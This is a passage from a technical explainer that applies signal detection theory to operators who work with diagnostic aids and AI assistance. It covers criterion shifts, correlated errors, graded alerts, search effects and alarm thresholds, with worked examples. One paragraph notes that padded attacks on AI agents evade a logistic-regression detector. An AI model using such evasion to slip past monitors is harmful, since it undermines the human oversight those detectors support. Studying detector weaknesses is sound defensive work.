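| 2 | 0.34 | −1.10 | 1.47 | 46% | 32% |
| 3 | 0.23 | −0.74 | 0.98 | 78% | 70% |

A given difference in how a case looks is weaker evidence when the operator has a lower d′. Moving one unit along the evidence scale multiplies the likelihood ratio by 20 for an operator with a d′ of 3, but by only 2.7 for an operator with a d′ of 1. An alert with a likelihood ratio of 18 therefore outweighs nearly any impression the weaker operator is likely to have, so that operator agrees with the aid almost all the time.

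As the operator's skill increases, both cutoffs approach the midpoint, as Douer and Meyer prove. Their factory experiment had two groups of students and two aids, so it offers four examples of the calculation:

| | Right gap between cutoffs, student d′ = 1 | Right gap between cutoffs, student d′ = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Aid with d′ = 1 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Aid with d′ = 2.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |

Multiplying each gap by the student's d′ gives a shift in ln β of about 1.6 for the weaker aid and 3.9 for the stronger one, in both groups of students. Shifts in ln β are therefore the better measure for comparing operators of different skill. Comparing cutoffs would make the skilled students seem to trust the aid less, even if both groups used it perfectly.

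### What the right cutoffs are worth

Moving the cutoffs changes how many signals the operator and aid catch together, and how many false alarms they raise. *Online Supplement 1* to *Leaving money on the table* (2025), a study of how efficiently people use diagnostic aids, gives the formulas. They use Φ(x), the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An operator with cutoff c has a hit rate of Φ(d′/2 − c) and a false-alarm rate of Φ(−d′/2 − c). In the running example, these are:

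| | Cutoff | Operator's hit rate | Operator's false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an alert | −1.10 | 98.2% | 54.1% |
| After silence | 1.47 | 32.0% | 0.68% |

The aid raises an alert for 90% of signals and stays silent for 10%, so the team's hit rate is an average with those weights:

Team hit rate = 0.90 × 98.2% + 0.10 × 32.0% = 91.6%

For noise cases, the weights are the aid's false-alarm rate and its complement:

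Team false-alarm rate = 0.05 × 54.1% + 0.95 × 0.68% = 3.35%

Bartlett and McCarley print the second formula with a mistake. They weight silent cases by 1 minus the operator's false-alarm rate after silence, when the weight should be 1 minus the aid's false-alarm rate. In the running example, the mistake adds only three false alarms per 10,000 cases. In the factory task with the weaker aid and the less skilled students, it would raise the calculated team false-alarm rate from 26% to 28%.

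In 10,000 cases, 100 of which contain signals, the team misses 8.4 signals on average and raises 332 false alarms. If each false alarm costs 1 unit and each miss costs 50, the total cost is 752. The next table compares this with the operator alone, the aid alone, and a team whose operator shifts ln β by the wrong amount. Costs are calculated from unrounded figures.

| | Signals missed | False alarms | Cost |
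|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 25.5 | 890 | 2,165 |
| Aid alone | 10 | 495 | 995 |
| Both, with the right shift | 8.4 | 332 | 752 |
| Both, with half the right shift | 12.1 | 400 | 1,007 |
| Both, with one and a half times the right shift | 8.7 | 405 | 840 |

With the right threshold shifts, the team costs about a quarter less than the aid alone, even though the operator is much less accurate than the aid. Accepting every alert without inspection would cost 495 units in false alarms, and inspecting the alerts reduces the cost of those cases to 348. Ignoring the silent cases would cost 500 units in missed signals, and inspecting them reduces this to 404.

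The operator who makes half the right shift has cutoffs of −0.38 and 0.90. This captures about four fifths of the possible saving over working alone, so the operator sees a large benefit from the aid, but the team's total cost is slightly higher than that of the aid by itself. The operator dismisses too many true alerts, which brings the cost of the alerted cases to 509, more than accepting every alert would cost. The cost after silences is 498, so inspecting over 9,000 silent cases saves only 2 units.

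In this example, shifting too far does less harm than shifting too little. Meyer and Kuchar show why in a more general analysis, which measures trust as the ratio of the actual shift to the correct one. As this ratio falls towards zero, performance approaches that of the operator alone, and as it becomes very large, performance approaches that of the aid alone. The aid is the better detector here, so the worst case of too much trust is less harmful than the worst case of too little. If the operator were more accurate than the aid, shifting too far would be the greater danger.

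### When an alert should not settle the matter

An alert from an informative aid always lowers the criterion, but not always far enough to favour declaring a signal. If misses and false alarms are equally costly, the criterion in the running example falls from 99 to 5.5 after an alert, so the operator should still pass a case unless their own evidence favours a signal by at least 5.5 to 1. *Online Supplement 1* assumes equal costs throughout, so its formula gives the same figure.

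For an operator with a d′ of 2, a criterion of 5.5 corresponds to a cutoff of 0.85. On average, they would declare a signal in 66 of the 585 alerts and dismiss the other 519 (89%), including about 40 signals. The team would make about 66 errors per 10,000 cases, compared with 95 if the operator worked alone and 505 if they accepted the aid's every answer. Even so, a manager who saw the operator dismiss so many alerts might well suspect that they had stopped paying attention.

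After silence, the right criterion is 940.5 and the cutoff is 3.42. The operator would declare a signal in about one silent case in 77,000, so inspecting silent cases would waste time at these costs.

After an alert, the criterion reaches 1 when a miss costs 5.5 times as much as a false alarm, which matches the 5.5-to-1 odds against a signal after an alert. At a criterion of 1, the operator should go along with whichever way their own evidence leans. In an ambiguous case, they should declare a signal if a miss costs more than that and pass it if a miss costs less. Bartlett and McCarley describe the operator's criterion after an alert as "relatively liberal", meaning that it is lower than after silence but may still be on the conservative side of neutral.

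The cost ratio also determines what an operator with almost no skill should do. When a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff after an alert moves towards minus infinity as d′ approaches zero, so this operator should accept every alert. When the two errors are equally bad, the cutoff moves towards plus infinity, so they should dismiss every alert. The advice to defer to a better aid therefore assumes that the aid's threshold suits the cost ratio. If an aid makes 505 errors and never raising an alert would produce 100, the aid's threshold is much too low for someone who minds both errors equally.

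### Perfect, useless and misleading aids

For a perfect aid, with H = 1 and F = 0, the criterion is zero after an alert and infinite after silence, so no evidence of the operator's own could justify disagreeing with the aid. More often, only one of the two rates is close to perfect. If the aid catches every signal but has a false-alarm rate of 5%, silence is conclusive and the operator needs to inspect only the alerts, with a criterion of 0.099 in the running example. If it never raises a false alarm but catches only 90% of signals, the operator should accept every alert and inspect the silent cases, with a criterion of 19.8. An error-free sample is weak grounds for treating either rate as perfect, because a zero in the formula makes the operator's own evidence irrelevant.

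An aid is useless when H equals F, because both likelihood ratios are then 1 and the criterion stays at 1.98 whether the aid alerts or stays silent. For example, an aid that flags 90% of signals is useless if it also flags 90% of noise cases.

If H is lower than F, the formulas set a higher criterion after an alert than after silence, the reverse of the usual advice. The logistic regression that Abbasi and colleagues tested had a hit rate of 3% and a false-alarm rate of 19% against padded attacks on AI agents. With the base rate and costs of the running example, the right criterion would be 12.5 after an alert from this model and 1.65 after silence.

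But that result assumes all the attacks are padded. The program caught 77% of ordinary attacks. If half the attacks were padded, its overall hit rate would be 40%, and an alert would have a likelihood ratio of 2.1. An alert would become uninformative only when about 78% of attacks were padded. Before treating alerts as reassurance, an operator would need good evidence that most attackers were padding their attacks, or some way of recognising whether the text under review was padded.

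### Graded alerts

When an aid has several levels of alert, the operator's criterion after each level should be the unaided criterion divided by that level's likelihood ratio. The middle alert in Wickens and Colcombe's first experiment had a likelihood ratio of about 0.7, so a pilot who heard it should have raised their criterion by about 44%.

To see what extra levels are worth, suppose the aid in the running example divides its alerts into strong and weak ones:

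| Output | Share of signals | Share of noise cases | Likelihood ratio | β | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong alert | 60% | 0.5% | 120 | 0.017 | −2.05 |
| Weak alert | 30% | 4.5% | 6.7 | 0.30 | −0.61 |
| Silence | 10% | 95% | 0.105 | 18.8 | 1.47 |

The operator should now accept 85% of false strong alerts but only 35% of false weak ones. The team's cost falls from 752 to 685 per 10,000 cases, although the aid detects no more than before. The saving comes from the operator being more sceptical of weak alerts. This is the most that the extra level could save, since it assumes that the operator uses all three cutoffs correctly.

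Experiments comparing graded aids with yes-or-no aids have produced mixed results. Bartlett and McCarley list several studies in which people did better with graded aids, including one with a four-level alarm and one with a visual search aid that ranked locations on a five-level scale. Other studies, including Wickens and Colcombe's, found no benefit.

If an aid shows the operator its score, the operator's threshold should vary continuously with that score instead of taking one of two values. If the scores also follow two bell curves of equal width, the operator should lower ln β by the aid's d′ for each unit the score is above the midpoint between the curves. The aid in the running example has a d′ of about 2.9, so an operator with a d′ of 2 should lower the cutoff by about 1.5 for each additional unit of score.

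*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proves a version of this rule that doesn't assume bell curves. This version reverses the arrangement by giving each level of the person's confidence its own threshold on the AI's confidence, above which the person should declare a signal. The costs alone determine how probable a signal must be before the person should declare one, which in the running example is again 1/51, or just under 2%.

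Their proof requires what they call *perfect alignment*, meaning that the probability of a signal never falls when either the person or the AI becomes more confident that one is present. Without it, a single threshold for each level of confidence may not be the best policy. For instance, if an AI tended to be most confident about a kind of case it usually got wrong, and the person could not recognise those cases, it might be best to declare a signal when the AI's score was moderate but not when it was very high.

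Alignment also makes the thresholds easier to learn from experience. With 5 levels of human confidence and 100 levels of AI confidence, there are 500 combinations, and without alignment an operator would have to learn the right response to each. Under alignment, there are only 5 thresholds to learn. Corvelo Benz and colleagues measure the difficulty by *regret*, the total value that a learner loses compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start. Without alignment, regret over T decisions can grow at least as fast as the square root of the product of T and the number of combinations. With alignment, their learning algorithm replaces the number of combinations with the number of human confidence levels, but introduces a logarithmic factor. In tests on data from two studies with human participants, a learner that assumed perfect alignment could do better than one that did not,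 even when alignment was only approximate.

These results assume that the learner discovers the truth after every decision, including decisions to pass a case. A trader can see afterwards how a stock they did not buy performed. But an operator who passes a silent case usually hears nothing more about it, so they learn little from experience alone about where to set the cutoff after silence.

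## Adjusting the thresholds when the aid and the operator are not independent

The cutoffs calculated so far assume that the aid's errors are unrelated to the operator's and that the operator inspects a case the same way after an alert as after silence. Both assumptions often fail. Meyer and Kuchar make both and warn that their estimates of an aid's benefits are probably too high because aids and operators often receive correlated information.

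### When the aid and the operator make the same mistakes

A faint tumour in dense tissue is hard for a radiologist to see, and it may be hard for software to detect for the same reason. If the software stays silent and the radiologist sees little, the silence adds less than it would if the software had examined something different. The operator therefore needs to know how probable the aid's output was, given what they have already seen. After an alert, they should declare a signal when

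ln L(x) + ln [P(alert | x, signal) / P(alert | x, noise)] > ln [(1 − p) / p] + ln U

Here x is the operator's impression, L(x) is its likelihood ratio, p is the base rate and U is the cost ratio from the previous section. If the errors are independent, the second term does not depend on x and becomes ln(H/F), and the rule is the same as before. After silence, the probabilities of silence replace those of an alert.

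At the other extreme, the aid may apply a fixed threshold to exactly the evidence the operator sees. An operator who knows x then knows whether the aid will raise an alert. The alert is equally probable for a signal and for noise with that x, so the second term is ln 1 = 0 and the cutoff should not move. The same is true if the aid works from a degraded copy of the operator's evidence, such as a blurred version of the same image. Lowering the cutoff after such an alert counts the same evidence twice.

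Most pairs fall between these extremes. To see what happens there, suppose the aid in the running example gives each case a score, that its scores follow two bell curves of equal width, and that it raises an alert above a fixed threshold. Let ρ be the correlation between the aid's score and the operator's impression, measured within signals and within noise cases. If ρ = 0.5, the likelihood ratios of an alert and a silence depend on how the case looks to the operator:

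| How the case looks to the operator | Likelihood ratio of an alert | Likelihood ratio of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Like typical noise (x = −1) | 21.8 | 0.38 |
| Ambiguous (x = 0) | 8.8 | 0.20 |
| Like a typical signal (x = 1) | 4.1 | 0.09 |
| Any impression, if errors are independent | 18 | 0.105 |

An alert on a case that already looks suspicious to the operator is weak evidence, because the same features may have triggered the aid. A shared cause is less likely when the case looks harmless to the operator, so an alert is then stronger evidence than it would be if the operator's and the aid's errors were independent.

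The best cutoffs are −1.40 after an alert and 2.04 after silence, compared with −1.10 and 1.47 for independent errors. The operator should therefore follow this aid more closely when the two share errors, because the aid is the better detector and its score already reflects much of what the operator sees.

Shared errors also remove most of the operator's value. An operator who kept the cutoffs for independent errors would accept 90% of false alerts, compared with 54% if the errors were independent, and would catch 6% of the signals the aid missed, compared with 32%. The team's expected loss would be about 1,000 units per 10,000 cases, compared with 752 if the errors were independent and 995 for the aid alone. Moving to the best cutoffs would reduce the loss only to about 985.

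The direction of the adjustment depends on who is more skilled. The factory task gives four combinations, and the last column of this table supposes that the students' errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the aid's:

| Aid's d′ | Student's d′ | Right gap between cutoffs, ρ = 0 | Right gap between cutoffs, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
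| 2.3 | 1 | 3.9 | Always agree with the aid |

When the aid and the operator are equally good, the gap shrinks by about a quarter. In the third row it is slightly negative, so the skilled student should be a little *less* willing to declare a defect after an alert. In this bell-curve model, an alert favours a signal only if the aid's d′ is greater than ρ times the operator's. Here the aid's d′ is 1, which is less than 0.5 × 2.3 = 1.15. The alert mostly indicates that a shared source of error has pushed both readings up, so the student should discount their own impression slightly.

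### The most that correlated detectors can achieve

If the aid has sensitivity a and the operator has sensitivity b, the best possible sensitivity of the two together is given by

d′² = (a² + b² − 2ρab) / (1 − ρ²)

For two detectors that each have a d′ of 1, the combined d′ is 1.41 when ρ = 0 and 1.15 when ρ = 0.5, and it approaches 1.00 as ρ approaches 1. These are upper bounds because they assume that the operator sees the aid's exact score and weights it correctly, and an alert or a silence gives the operator less information than the score.

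In the running example, the bound is 3.54 for independent errors and 2.99 when ρ = 0.5, barely above the 2.93 that the aid achieves alone. It falls to 2.93 when ρ is 0.68, the ratio of the operator's sensitivity to the aid's. As ρ increases further, the bound rises again. This rise is a real effect, similar to using a second microphone to record background noise and subtract it from the first microphone's recording. But using it requires a precise score and an accurate estimate of ρ. An operator with a yes-or-no alarm lacks the score and may not have the estimate.

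A negative correlation between the aid's errors and the operator's is better than none. If two detectors with a d′ of 1 tended to err on different cases, with ρ = −0.5, the bound would be 2.00. An organisation choosing between two equally accurate aids should therefore prefer the one whose errors are less like its operators'.

### Measuring shared errors

Measuring the correlation requires cases whose true status is known and operators who cannot see the aid's output. The correlation must also be calculated separately for signal and noise cases. Two excellent detectors will agree on nearly every case because both are usually right, so their overall rate of agreement is a poor measure of shared errors.

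A simple check for independence is to compare the operator's unaided hit rate on the signals the aid caught with their hit rate on the signals it missed. In the running example, an unaided operator catches 74% of signals overall. If the errors were independent, the rate would be the same in both groups. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be 78% for the signals the aid caught and 41% for those it missed.

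An organisation can also estimate the second term of the general rule directly, without assuming bell curves. It asks operators to rate their confidence on a scale of, say, five levels, then calculates the share of signals and the share of noise cases that triggered an alert at each level. Dividing the first share by the second gives the likelihood ratio of an alert at that confidence level. The difficulty is finding enough signals. Even 100 known signals leave an average of only 20 per level, and the aid will have missed few of those.

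### When a mark steers the search

The second assumption is that an alert does not affect how the operator gathers evidence. Meyer and Kuchar cite a 1995 experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto whose data suggest that people's sensitivity may differ with and without an alert. A possible reason is that people pay more attention and collect evidence more carefully after an alert.

Many aids also mark the location of what they detect, which can prevent errors that no change of cutoff would prevent. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes a study in which Kundel and Nodine tracked the eyes of radiologists searching chest X-rays for nodules. In about 30% of the errors, the radiologist never looked at the nodule. In another 25%, they looked at it for less than 0.6 seconds, which Kundel and Nodine counted as a failure to recognise it. In the remaining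 45%, they looked for longer but still made the wrong decision. A lower cutoff can help only when the radiologist has some evidence to judge, but a mark can direct their eyes to a nodule they would have overlooked.

The danger is that a mark in the wrong place draws attention away from the signal. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested this with students who had no previous training in reading mammograms. In each condition, they searched 1,000 images, of which 100 contained a cancer that Kunar had inserted. The aid drew a red box on some images:

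| | Box on the cancer | Box elsewhere | No box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 images with cancer | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 900 images without cancer | – | 225 | 675 |

Given these numbers, a student should use different thresholds for different parts of the same image. Of the 305 images with a box, 60 (20%) had a cancer inside it. Another 20 (7%) had a cancer elsewhere, a rate below the 10% risk before the aid's output. The student should therefore be much more willing to declare a cancer inside the box and slightly less willing to declare one outside it. Using the aid correctly causes some extra misses outside the box, so those misses alone don't show that people rely on it too much.

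In the first experiment, the students either saw the boxes automatically with each image or gave an answer first and then chose whether to check the aid. When they had the choice, they checked on only 34% of trials. The miss rate was lower with automatic boxes than with optional ones (26% versus 32%), but the false-alarm rate was higher (30% versus 17%). Overall sensitivity did not differ. Kunar discarded 14% of the responses as too fast or too slow, and excluded one student for answering most trials in under a fifth of a second, so some of the students may not have been searching very carefully.

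The second experiment, with 20 students, compared automatic boxes with a *confirm* procedure, in which the student first searched the image and answered without the aid, then always saw its output and answered again. The miss rate fell from 29% with automatic boxes to 21% with the confirm procedure, with no significant change in false alarms. The benefit came from images where the box was in the wrong place. When the box was on the cancer, students missed 11% with the confirm procedure, compared with 6% with automatic boxes. Kunar suggests that students who had already decided there was no cancer were more likely to dismiss a correct box.

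The students may not have found more cancers in the confirm procedure. Their second answers took about half a second on average, compared with 1.25 seconds for the first, so they were probably not searching again. They only had to answer "present" or "absent", not point to the cancer, so a student who saw a box in the wrong place and changed their answer to "present" would be scored as correct. In a clinic, that student would have sent the doctors to the wrong spot. Kunar recommends that future experiments ask people to click on the cancer. She also calls the results puzzling, because overall sensitivity did not improve and a greater willingness to answer "present" should have increased false alarms.

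Across both experiments, sensitivity was highest when the aid was correct and lowest when it was incorrect. The cutoff formulas cannot use these figures directly, because an operator does not know whether the aid is correct. They need one d′ for all images with a box and another for all images without one.

### When silence ends the search early

People who search for something rare tend to stop too soon. Kunar describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Wolfe and Van Wert later attributed the extra misses to people demanding more evidence before they declare a target and giving up the search earlier. In a study by Rich and colleagues, people looking for rare targets made fewer eye movements and more often failed to look at the target.

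The aid's silence makes a signal less probable, just as a lower base rate does, so it may lead operators both to raise their criterion and to shorten their search. Raising the criterion is correct if the increase is the right size. A shorter search may also be sensible when time is scarce, but it weakens the operator's evidence. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of research on lung cancer detection, reports a strong association between how much of an image readers looked at and how many lesions they correctly identified.

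Even the expectation of help may shorten a search. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman in which people's first look covered less of an image when they knew an aid's marks would follow than when they had no aid. This is a drawback of the confirm procedure, which depends on a thorough first look.

*The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) tested whether, when an aid raises no alert, showing a negative message has a different effect from showing none. In four experiments with 152 participants in total, people searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. The aid showed its written messages beside the image and did not mark the image itself. It raised an alert for 20 of the 30 cancers and for 90 of the 270 healthy images. The alert read "Cancer Present" in two experiments and "Cancer Likely" in the other two. For each wording, one experiment left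 the remaining images without a message, and the other labelled them "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

In all four experiments, the probability of cancer was 18% after an alert and 5% otherwise, whether the aid displayed nothing or "Cancer Absent". The right criterion shift was therefore also the same, at ln 4, or 1.39. But participants missed more cancers overall when every image had a message, and their misses and cutoffs differed more between the aid's two outputs. The definite wording also produced larger differences than the tentative one.

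The version that displayed only "Cancer Present" alerts led to the fewest misses, while false alarms were similar in all four versions. Patterson and Kunar recommend testing this version in clinics. They had predicted that people would search more thoroughly when the aid displayed nothing than when it displayed "Cancer Absent", and the misses fit that prediction. But a higher cutoff after "Cancer Absent" would also cause more misses, even if people searched just as thoroughly. The paper's analysis covers errors but not where people looked or for how long.

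When the aid's only message was "Cancer Likely", participants missed *more* cancers after an alert than after silence, a result that remains unexplained. Patterson and Kunar also treat any increase in errors when the aid is wrong as over-reliance, but an operator who follows the contingent criterion rule will also make more errors in those cases. Since the participants did not know how accurate the aid was, they could not calculate the right shift in threshold.

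### What an unfinished search can justify

If the operator never looks at the part of a case that contains the signal, a signal gives the same impression as noise. Suppose that they search thoroughly enough to look at a signal with probability s. The likelihood ratio of their impression is then

s × L(x) + (1 − s)

where L(x) is the likelihood ratio after a complete search. However harmless the case looks, this cannot fall below 1 − s, because the signal may be in the part they did not search.

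Suppose that the operator in the running example looks at only 60% of the signals in silent cases. The criterion after silence is still 18.81, but the operator needs stronger evidence to meet it. L(x) must be at least (18.81 − 0.4) / 0.6 = 30.7, which raises the cutoff from 1.47 to 1.71. The operator would catch about 14% of the signals the aid missed, compared with 32% after a complete search. Lowering the cutoff would catch more of them, but it would add too many false alarms to be worthwhile.

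After an alert, the criterion is 0.11. If the operator's search reaches only 60% of signals (s = 0.6), the likelihood ratio can never fall below 0.4, so the operator should accept every alert. Dismissing an alert is justified only if the search would have reached at least 89% of signals. An operator who glances at a marked spot, sees nothing and moves on has not met this standard, unless the aid's marks are almost always in the right place.

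### Using a separate sensitivity for each output

When the operator searches more carefully after an alert than after silence, the two criteria stay the same, but each ln β has to be divided by the d′ for that output to give the cutoff. Suppose the operator in the running example has a d′ of 2.5 after an alert and 1.5 after silence, instead of 2 in both cases:

| | Cutoff after an alert | Cutoff after silence | Signals missed | Cost per 10,000 cases |
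|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ of 2 throughout | −1.10 | 1.47 | 8.4 | 752 |
| d′ of 2.5 and 1.5, old cutoffs | −1.10 | 1.47 | 8.5 | 767 |
| d′ of 2.5 and 1.5, new cutoffs | −0.88 | 1.96 | 10.3 | 726 |

With the new cutoffs, the operator trusts their own judgement more after an alert and less after silence. The team misses more signals but raises far fewer false alarms. In this example, paying more attention to alerts and less to silences reduces the total cost, as long as the operator adjusts both cutoffs to match.

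A low d′ after silence can mean that the operator stopped searching early, or that the operator and the aid tend to make the same errors. When errors are shared, the signals that the aid misses look fainter than average to the operator, and its false alerts look more suspicious. With a correlation of 0.5 and the original cutoffs, an operator with a true d′ of 2 would appear to have a d′ of about 1.0 after alerts and 1.1 after silences, even if they inspected every case equally well. To find the cause, an organisation can have operators judge the same silent cases again without knowing the aid's output. A d′ that stays low means the cases are hard, while a rise means the silence was changing how operators inspected them.

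A similar method corrects the cutoffs for shared errors. The operator keeps the criteria of 0.11 and 18.81, but compares each case with typical signals and noise among cases where the aid gave the same output. With a correlation of 0.5, the noise and signal curves peak at about 0.0 and 1.1 among alerted cases, and at about −1.1 and 0.1 among silent ones. The midpoint between the peaks is no longer zero, so each cutoff is that midpoint plus ln β / d′, where β is the criterion and d′ is the distance between the peaks. This gives about −1.5 after an alert and 2.0 after silence, close to the exact values of −1.40 and 2.04.

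## Judging whether the pair does better than either alone

An operator and an aid together have a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. Putting those rates into the formula for d′ gives the pair's *effective sensitivity*, the d′ that a single detector would need to match those rates. In the running example, the operator has a d′ of 2 and the aid has a d′ of 2.93. With the right criteria and independent errors, they catch 91.6% of signals and raise false alarms in 3.35% of noise cases, so their effective sensitivity is z(0.916) − z(0.0335) = 3.21.

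The obvious benchmark is the better detector working alone. Under the strategy Bartlett and McCarley call "best decides", an operator who is more sensitive than the aid ignores it, and one who is less sensitive always adopts its answer. The pair's sensitivity is then the higher of the two values, here 2.93. A pair that scores lower would do better by relying only on its more sensitive member.

Whether the pair does better than either member alone depends on what happens when they disagree. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove this for accuracy in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* A pair that always keeps an answer both members gave is more accurate than either alone if and only if the operator is right more often than wrong when overruling the aid, and the aid is right more often than wrong when the operator gives way.

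When some errors do more harm than others, each overruling has to be weighted by the harm it prevents or causes. In the running example, the operator's overrulings prevent more harm than they cause, so the pair's errors do about a quarter less harm than the aid's would if it worked alone.

### The ceiling, and what a yes-or-no alert loses

When errors are independent, the upper bound given earlier for an aid that shares its exact score simplifies to

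√(h² + a²)

where h is the operator's d′ and a is the aid's. In the running example this is 3.54.

A yes-or-no alert yields less because it doesn't show how strong the aid's evidence was. Suppose the aid's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for signals and one for noise. A score exactly at the alarm threshold might then be 1.7 times as probable for a signal as for noise, while a score one standard deviation higher would be 32 times as probable. The operator sees the same alert in both cases and has to treat it as 18 times as probable for a signal as for noise.

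Even a crude use of the scores can beat the best use of alerts. Bartlett and McCarley describe a model in which the operator gives both pieces of evidence equal weight, whichever detector is better. Its effective sensitivity is (h + a)/√2, which is 3.48 in the running example. Equal weighting works badly when one detector is much better than the other. With sensitivities of 1 and 3, it gives 2.83, less than the better detector alone.

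Meyer and Kuchar calculated the most that a pair can achieve with a yes-or-no aid. For each combination of sensitivities, they varied the aid's alarm threshold, giving the operator the best two cutoffs each time, until the pair's effective sensitivity peaked. For an operator with a d′ of 1, the results are:

| Aid's d′ | Better detector alone | Best pair with a yes-or-no alert | Ceiling with the full score |
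|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.06 | 2.24 |

The gain is largest when the two are equally good. If signals and noise are equally common and both kinds of error are equally serious, the pair in the middle row is right in 74% of cases, compared with 69% for either member alone. In the bottom row, adding the operator raises accuracy only from 84.1% to 84.8%, which may not justify the operator's salary, depending on how serious each kind of error is.

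Meyer and Kuchar also fitted an approximation to their results:

effective sensitivity ≈ √(h² + a² − 0.3ha)

The formula explains 99.7% of the variation in the computed values. For the running example it gives 3.29, slightly above the exact 3.21. It is less dependable for very weak aids. When the aid's d′ is below 0.3 times the operator's, the formula gives a value lower than the operator's own d′. The best attainable value cannot be that low, because the operator could ignore the aid.

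Douer and Meyer misprint the last term as 0.3h²a² in their report of the factory experiment. Their printed version would give 1.51 in the running example, worse than the operator alone. The predictions they list for the experiment fit the correct formula. *Online Supplement 1* to *Leaving money on the table* also has the correct formula and notes that the formula assumes an alarm threshold chosen to suit the pair.

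### Too much weight and too little

The pair reaches these maximum values only if the operator shifts the criterion correctly. The next table shows effective sensitivity when the shift is wrong, with the operator's d′ held at 1. It assumes that the best criterion without the aid would be at the midpoint.

| Operator's shift in ln β | Aid with d′ = 0.5 | Aid with d′ = 1 | Aid with d′ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
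| None (ignores the aid) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the right shift | 1.06 | 1.23 | 1.86 |
| The right shift | 1.08 | 1.30 | 2.06 |
| Twice the right shift | 1.01 | 1.17 | 2.00 |
| Unlimited (always agrees with the aid) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

As the earlier comparison suggested, relying too much on the weaker detector does more harm than relying on it too little. Giving the weak aid too little weight loses at most 0.08, but an operator who always obeys it loses half their sensitivity because they ignore their own better evidence. With the strong aid, an operator who makes only half the right threshold shift overrules the aid too often on weak evidence, and the pair does worse than the aid alone. The operator has to make about 70% of the right shift for the pair to match the aid.

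The same thing happens in the running example. Shifting the threshold by half the right amount gives an effective sensitivity of 2.92, which is no better than the aid's 2.93 and agrees with the slightly higher cost calculated earlier. When the two detectors are equally good, weighting errors matter less, because with any shift in the right direction the pair does better than either member alone.

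Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed experiments on many kinds of task in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* and found that human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan, where the research was done, the review covered 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, and combinations were more promising in tasks where humans outperformed the AI. This may be because the person usually has the final say. If people give the AI's advice too little weight, the combined performance moves closer to their own, which does little harm when they are better than the AI.

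Campagner and colleagues' data fit this explanation. They examined seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final one. Clinician and AI together did better than either alone in only three. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

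But their counts suggest that the clinicians in those four studies rejected the AI's answer too readily. Clinicians kept their answer 86% of the time when only they had been right at first, but switched to the AI's answer just 34% of the time when only the AI had been right. They were right to keep their answer over the AI's 1,019 times and wrong to do so 1,339 times. The clinicians made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, which may have made them reluctant to change it, so the figures might be different if the AI's answer had come first.

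The largest gain came in a study of spinal X-rays, where the orthopaedists were right in 79% of cases, the AI in 78% and the two together in 88%. Meyer and Kuchar's analysis would predict such a gain for two equally good detectors, but the study involved only seven orthopaedists and 12 images.

### Choosing the alarm threshold and the criteria together

So far, we have treated the aid's alarm threshold as fixed, but its designer can usually change it. The running example shows why Sorkin and Woods warned designers against simply choosing the threshold that would be best if the aid worked alone.

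Suppose misses and false alarms are equally bad. The next table gives the average number of errors per 10,000 cases at three alarm thresholds. In each row, the operator uses the best criteria for that threshold.

| Alarm threshold | Aid's hit rate | Aid's false-alarm rate | Errors, aid alone | Errors, pair | Pair's effective sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 5% | 505 | 66 | 2.96 |
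| Best for the aid alone | 46% | 0.12% | 66 | 59 | 3.15 |
| Best for the pair | 68% | 0.7% | 100 | 53 | 3.25 |

An aid that works alone needs a very strict alert threshold here, because nobody will catch its false alarms. If an operator inspects the alerts, the aid can raise more of them. At the best threshold for the pair, the aid alone would make 100 errors, as many as a broken aid that never raised an alert, but it is the most useful of the three when paired with an operator.

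The first row also shows how a poorly set alarm threshold can exaggerate the benefit of adding an operator. The operator cuts errors from 505 to 66, but the designer could have achieved the same result without one by raising the threshold. A fair test compares the pair with an aid whose threshold suits the costs. The original running example meets this condition, because when a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the aid's threshold is already close to the best for both the aid alone and the pair.

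Changing the alarm threshold also changes how much evidence an alert or a silence provides, so the operator needs new criteria. If the two errors are equally bad, the right criterion after an alert is 5.5 at the original threshold but about 1 at the best threshold for the pair, because half of the alerts are then correct. If the designer changed the threshold without telling the operator, and the operator kept the old criteria, the pair would make 64 errors instead of 53 and lose nearly all of the benefit of the change.

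Lehto, Papastavrou and colleagues (2000), in *An experimental comparison of conservative versus optimal collision avoidance warning system thresholds*, tested the idea in a simulator with ten drivers who earned money for safe decisions about overtaking. A warning sounded when the probability that the gap was too short exceeded a threshold. The best threshold for the warning system alone produced no misses but frequent false alarms. The threshold calculated for driver and system together produced some misses but no false alarms, and the drivers did best with it. With the system-only threshold, four of the ten sometimes ignored the warning and made risky attempts to pass, possibly because of earlier false alarms.

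In this experiment the pair needed a higher alarm threshold than the aid alone, whereas in the table above it needed a lower one. A designer therefore cannot rely on a general rule such as "alert more often when a human will check". Sorkin and Woods add that the choice should take account of the operator's workload. In the table, the original threshold produces 585 alerts per 10,000 cases, and the best one for the pair produces 136.

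### How much of the decision belongs to the operator

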